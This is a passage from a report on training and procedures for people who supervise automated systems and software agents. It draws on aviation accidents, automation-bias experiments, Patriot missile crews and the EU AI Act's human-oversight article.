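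People may choose a remedy without finding the cause. When Mittal and colleagues asked users what they would do differently in the longer term, those who had experienced a failure most often said they would change the agent's instructions. Changing the instructions helps if they were unclear, but not if the search tool was down.

An experiment on diagnosis would need several causes that produce the same error. Suppose an agent has to make a table of current train fares, and in every faulty run one fare is a year out of date. There could be three causes, each equally common:

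- The train company's website is down, so the agent uses an archived page, as its designers intended.
- The website is working, but a bug in the browsing tool keeps sending the agent an old copy of the page.
- Both the website and the tool are working, but the instructions allow any source and the agent picks an outdated travel guide.

The table of fares would look the same each time, but the trace would contain evidence of the cause. Participants would also see correct tables. For each run, they would say whether the table was right, name the cause of any error, point to their evidence and choose what to do next. The researchers should then tell participants about any errors they missed and ask them to diagnose those too. Otherwise, the study would measure diagnosis only among people who are good at detecting errors.

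The researchers could compare a plain trace, one with requirements and assumptions, and one with a separate record of which websites and tools were working. The requirements and assumptions might help most with detection, and the separate record with diagnosis. They would need about 170 faulty runs for each interface, compared with 24 in the third Magentic-UI study, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct diagnoses from 50% to 65%. They would need more if each person judged several runs.

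The researchers should remove the decisive evidence from some runs, so that the right answer is "I can't tell". An interface that makes people more confident about the cause in those runs would be harmful, even if it improved their score in the others.

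## Training and procedures for supervisors

A record of which websites and tools were working helps supervisors only if they look at it and know what the entries mean. Supervisors also need to learn what each fallback mode looks like from outside, so that they don't mistake it for a fault. They should practice checking one indication against another and prepare for events unlike any they have rehearsed.

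On 13 December 1994, an ignition light came on in a twin-engined commuter aircraft approaching Raleigh-Durham airport in North Carolina. A momentary torque problem had triggered the light, but the captain misread it as a sign of engine failure. He then departed from the approved procedures for flying on one engine and for recovering from a stall. The aircraft crashed, and 15 of the 20 people on board died.

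The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked the Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade body, to begin work on guidelines for an engine-failure indicator. The association later studied accidents and incidents in which one engine had a harmless malfunction and the pilots responded wrongly. An indicator might have helped this captain, but so might knowing that the light can come on when the engine hasn't failed.

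### Letting trainees see an aid fail

Warning people that an automated aid can fail is much less effective than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by calling up gauges and graphs, which each disappeared after ten seconds.

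In the first session, the students learned to find faults by hand. In the second, they were all told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then missed two of the 10 practice faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest. In the test, the aid missed two of 14 faults and misdiagnosed another.

| Result in the test | Warning only | Warning and experience of missed faults |
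|---|---|---|
| Readings called up per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

After missing one fault during the test, the first group was almost level with the second. At work, the first missed fault might cause damage, so it is better for supervisors to miss one in training.

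But the practice did not protect the students from the false diagnosis. Those who accepted it had checked an average of 49% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 89% for those who rejected it. About a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at every reading needed to disprove it. These students may have needed a better understanding of the readings more than a reminder to check them.

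An earlier experiment by the same group, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, had the reverse result. The aid gave false diagnoses in training, and trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system any more closely while the aid was silent. A course therefore has to include both missed faults and false diagnoses. For the delivery robot, trainees should see a bad sensor that triggers no alarm and a robot that reports fog in clear air.

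Both experiments were small, and the trainees were new to the simulated plant. The test with missed faults took place on the same day as the training, so it can't show whether the habit of checking would last through a month of trouble-free work. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that failures of an aid affected people more strongly than good experiences with it. That is encouraging, but an employer can't use it to decide when to repeat the training.

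*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the field, concludes more pessimistically that simple practice can't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on an aid without checking it enough. The two findings are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". A fall from 80% to 18% would be worth having, even though some people still missed the fault.

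Trainers should also tell trainees that the failure rate in training is exaggerated. An aid that misses two faults in ten needs constant checking, but one that misses two in a thousand may not, and a supervisor who checks the second as often as the first has less time for other work.

### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes how Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched the ones in their training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in forms they hadn't met before.

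Geven's explanation is that ordinary drills do not train people to recognise a failure. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is an engine failure practises responding to it but not recognising it. Recognising faults is most of the job for a supervisor who has to tell them apart from difficult conditions.

The experiment compared two kinds of test, not two kinds of training, so it doesn't prove that more varied training would help. The unfamiliar versions may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to surprise.

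A Dutch experiment published in 2018 compared two kinds of training. Twenty airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, a type that most of them no longer flew. Each pilot did 14 practice runs, with the same number of each type of failure. One group of ten repeated each failure in a block and knew in advance what would break. For the other ten, the failures alternated, and their timing, the side affected and the wind varied. These pilots knew only that something would go wrong, and learned what it was after the first run of each pair.

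In the main test, the right engine began to lose power during the take-off run, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised both failures separately, but never together and never through to a landing. At low speed, thrust from the good engine could roll the aircraft more than the controls could correct, so the pilots had to land fast or use little power.

Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the other eight lost control in the air. Three pilots in the predictable-practice group responded to the loss of roll control by adding power, which made the problem worse. The pilots with varied practice did not name the failures significantly faster, but they rated the events as easier to understand.

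In a separate test, the displayed airspeed fell by one knot per second while the real speed stayed normal. Neither group had practised this. On average, the varied group identified the fault in 118 seconds and the other group in 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Varied practice seems to have taught these pilots how uneven thrust behaves rather than how to diagnose faults in general. Operators who want supervisors to recognise sensor faults should therefore include them in training.

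The varied group also took longer to identify some of the failures during practice, so a training department that judged the two courses by performance in those sessions would probably have kept the less effective one.

Each pilot practiced for only about half an hour, and the tests followed almost immediately. The varied group had both more variety and less warning, so the experiment can't show which helped. It also took place in a simulator, where pilots expect something to go wrong eventually.

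*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and Recker, 2014) reports a study of 16 airline pilots who flew a 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the aircraft had held up fairly well, even though many rarely practised. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Refresher training that concentrates on handling may therefore miss the cognitive skills that most need practice.

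### What Patriot crews found difficult

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them automatically. In both Gulf wars, it engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while its operators monitored it. Hawley and colleagues write that it also engaged friendly forces unacceptably often, especially in the second war, because of mistakes in classifying what it was tracking.

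In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators. The interviewees ranked eight difficulties by how much each could harm a mission. The table shows the average of the rankings the researchers used, where 8 is the most harmful.

| Difficulty | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Not fully understanding how the system works | 6.9 |
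| Failing to understand and combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the situation | 5.1 |
| Fixing on one piece of information and neglecting the rest | 4.8 |
| Not knowing which mode the system is in | 4.3 |
| Identifying a target when the information conflicts | 3.8 |
| Accepting the system's recommendations uncritically | 3.0 |
| Doing two crew members' jobs at once | 2.8 |

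Interviewees put understanding the system first because so much else depends on it. An operator may know which settings to change after a certain message but not what the change does to the system. That operator can follow the procedure but is unlikely to notice when the result is odd. Soldiers said they had gained much of their deeper knowledge on their own, often on deployment, when they had time and access to the equipment.

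Drzymala and colleagues therefore recommend teaching why the system acts as it does, as well as how to operate it. They also recommend discussion exercises, away from the equipment, in which crews work through the indirect effects of an action. For the delivery robot, a trainee might explain how the failure of one of its two laser sensors affects its speed, its stopping distance and the rest of its round.

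The low rank for uncritical acceptance is harder to interpret. Most interviewees said the Army stressed the danger so heavily that crews would not simply go along with the system when deciding whether to fire. The most experienced soldiers thought operators might still rely on it too much in other ways. Their doubts deserve some weight, since a warning alone did little for the engineering students. However, a student in a laboratory has much less reason to remember a warning than a soldier who may shoot down a friendly aircraft.

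Long periods of monitoring are also difficult to rehearse. Patriot crews on deployment typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time, but they rarely monitor for that long in training. A trainee who catches a fault 20 minutes into an exercise might miss the same fault 10 hours into a quiet shift.

Role confusion can affect remote crews too. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues studied the 2018 crash of a British Army Watchkeeper drone during crew training. Five people were in the ground control station at the time, and one lesson Lynch and colleagues draw is that each operator needs a clearly defined role.

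Patriot evaluations often score the outcome, such as whether the crew destroyed the incoming missile. A crew that monitored poorly can still pass if the automation happens to be right. Drzymala and colleagues want evaluators to score the supervision as well. For a person supervising a robot, that could mean recording whether they compared the two lasers before deciding, even when the decision was correct.

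These rankings show what experienced people worry about, not how often each difficulty leads to a mistake. Drzymala and colleagues also propose teamwork training and having crew members learn one another's jobs, but they did not test whether any of their seven training proposals improves performance.

### Actions that are safe whatever the cause

Some procedures let a supervisor act safely before knowing what is wrong. The best-known example is the airliner procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots set a known nose angle (pitch) and engine thrust, and only then work out which instrument is at fault.

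In the version for the Airbus A330 at the time of the Air France accident in 2009, a crew that judged the flight to be at risk would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Switch off the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the guidance symbols on the display, since all of them may be using the false speed.
2. Above 10,000 feet, hold the nose 5 degrees above the horizon and set climb thrust.
3. Once the aircraft is safely above the terrain, level off and look up the pitch and thrust for its weight and altitude.
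4. Compare the speed displays with one another and with the speed that the table predicts, and stop using any that disagree.

The procedure works because an aircraft of known weight, in a known configuration, settles at a predictable speed for a given pitch and thrust. Crews can read pitch and set thrust without the probes that measure airspeed, so it makes little difference whether ice has blocked a probe, a computer has failed or an insect has nested in a tube. If the airspeed reading was correct all along, the crew has lost a little time and perhaps changed altitude.

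The last step is a residual check like the one for the water tank. A display that differs from the table's prediction by 80 knots is probably wrong.

A safe action must be tolerable under every likely explanation of the problem and must not rely on the information in doubt. It should also leave time for diagnosis. If such an action is available, the supervisor can take it without first estimating the probability of a fault and comparing it with the intervention threshold. For example, a delivery robot can wait on a wide pavement whether it has met fog or has a bad sensor. The operator of a software agent can withdraw the agent's permission to send, delete or pay while leaving it able to read.

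Such a procedure still depends on someone remembering to use it, and the crew of flight 447 never started it. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns in a study of startle and surprise that pilots may abandon a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind. The first steps should therefore be few enough to do from memory, and supervisors should practice recognizing the sign that calls for them.

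### When no such action exists

Sometimes two explanations call for opposite actions. If an aircraft's wing stalls, the pilot has to lower the nose. Much more rarely, ice makes the tailplane stall, and the nose drops. The pilot then has to pull back on the control column, which would make a wing stall worse. Pilots therefore have to learn the signs that distinguish the two stalls, and which one their aircraft type is likely to suffer.

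The water tank can create the same problem, because letting water out is right if the level is rising but wrong if the sensor is drifting, and doing nothing also carries risk. Operators can handle this with a quick check chosen in advance, such as reading the second level sensor, and a rule for what to do if the check is inconclusive.

Stopping is not a safe response for a robot in the middle of a road crossing or a robotaxi on an elevated ring road. It can also cause problems for software agents. If an operator halts an agent halfway through moving customer records between two databases, some records may be in both databases and some in neither. Designers can reduce this problem by dividing the work into steps that either finish completely or have no effect, so that a stop command always leaves the records consistent.

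More training won't help much when the possible causes require opposite actions and the supervisor has no time to check which one is present. The alternatives are to automate the response, design the system to avoid the situation, or choose an action beforehand based on which mistake would do more harm.

### Pilot training after the accidents of 2009

Two fatal stalls in 2009 changed what airline pilots practise. One was the Air France accident. The other was Colgan Air flight 3407, which crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The aircraft had slowed too much on its approach, and when the stall warning activated, the captain pulled the nose up instead of lowering it. US investigators thought it unlikely that he was trying to recover from a tailplane stall, and found his reaction more consistent with startle and confusion.

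Before these accidents, stall exercises usually ended at the first warning, and instructors often judged pilots by how little height they lost. That encouraged pilots to add power and hold the nose up. In 2012, the FAA issued guidance that made lowering the nose to reduce the angle of attack the first priority, even if the aircraft lost height.

An FAA rule of November 2013 then required airlines to add several simulator exercises by 2019, including recovery from a full stall, recovery from unusual attitudes, and manual flight without reliable airspeed. The deadline was long partly because many simulators did not reproduce an aircraft's behaviour beyond the point of stall. A simulator that misrepresents a failure can teach pilots to look for the wrong signs. European rules also introduced training in preventing and recovering from stalls and other upsets, and in coping with surprise.

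These changes gave pilots practice in events they had previously only read about, but the practice was not necessarily surprising. A full stall is still a predictable drill if it appears on the day's timetable, and the 18 pilots in the 747 simulator handled predictable drills perfectly. The Flight Safety Foundation has pointed out that pilots routinely practise engine failures, fires and loss of cabin pressure, while recent accidents more often involved highly unusual events. Even if regulators add unusual events from the last decade to the syllabus, the next one may not resemble them.

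It is also hard to say how many accidents the new training has prevented, because fatal stalls in airliners were already rare, and aircraft, procedures and hiring rules changed over the same years.

### People who supervise software agents

For software agents, the most relevant evidence comes from the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, although it was not designed to test training. People fixed more of the silent defects after the researchers showed them their results. Seeing their own mistakes may have helped, as it helped the students with the spacecraft, but practice with the tasks could explain some of the gain. Everyday use of agents made no detectable difference in that study, so it is probably no substitute for training.

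Drawing on the training experiments, a company could train supervisors on practice runs with known faults, using a fault-injecting program like the one Iannillo and colleagues placed between agents and their tools. In some runs, the search tool would return an error. In others, it would return results for the wrong query and report success. Trainees would say whether the report was sound, what had gone wrong and what they would do next, and would then see the answer.

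Practice exercises should also include agents that are coping properly with degraded conditions, for example by waiting for a busy server or submitting a partial report that lists what is missing. Otherwise trainees could get a perfect score by calling every slow or incomplete run a fault, and would go back to work ready to stop agents that should be left alone.

Agents also change faster than aircraft do. A trainee who learns in March that long pauses mean a busy server may be wrong by June because an update has made the agent pause for another reason. Each new version should come with a short note on its fallback modes and how they appear in the log. Testing trainees on different faults three months after training would show whether they had kept the skill or only remembered the exercises.

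### What the rules ask

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it so that they can detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

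In this report's terms, a dysfunction is roughly a malfunction, and unexpected performance would include many automation surprises in which nothing has broken. The Act doesn't require overseers to distinguish the two, but they will often have to before they can address either.

The Act also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Practice with real failures would serve that purpose better than a paragraph in the manual. Of the students who received only a warning, 80% overlooked the first fault that the aid missed. The Act doesn't, however, specify the content or length of any training.

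These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems whose use makes them high-risk, such as those for hiring or credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Many office and coding agents will fall outside Article 14 because nobody uses them for a high-risk purpose. Article 14 also doesn't directly govern robotaxis, because road vehicles have separate approval rules.

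IEEE Standard 1023, a recommended practice for human factors engineering in nuclear plants, recommends that designers address how users will recognise a malfunction and how they will respond. A designer who writes this down for each fallback mode will also have written much of the training course. If users can't recognise a fault from the display, the display needs to change.
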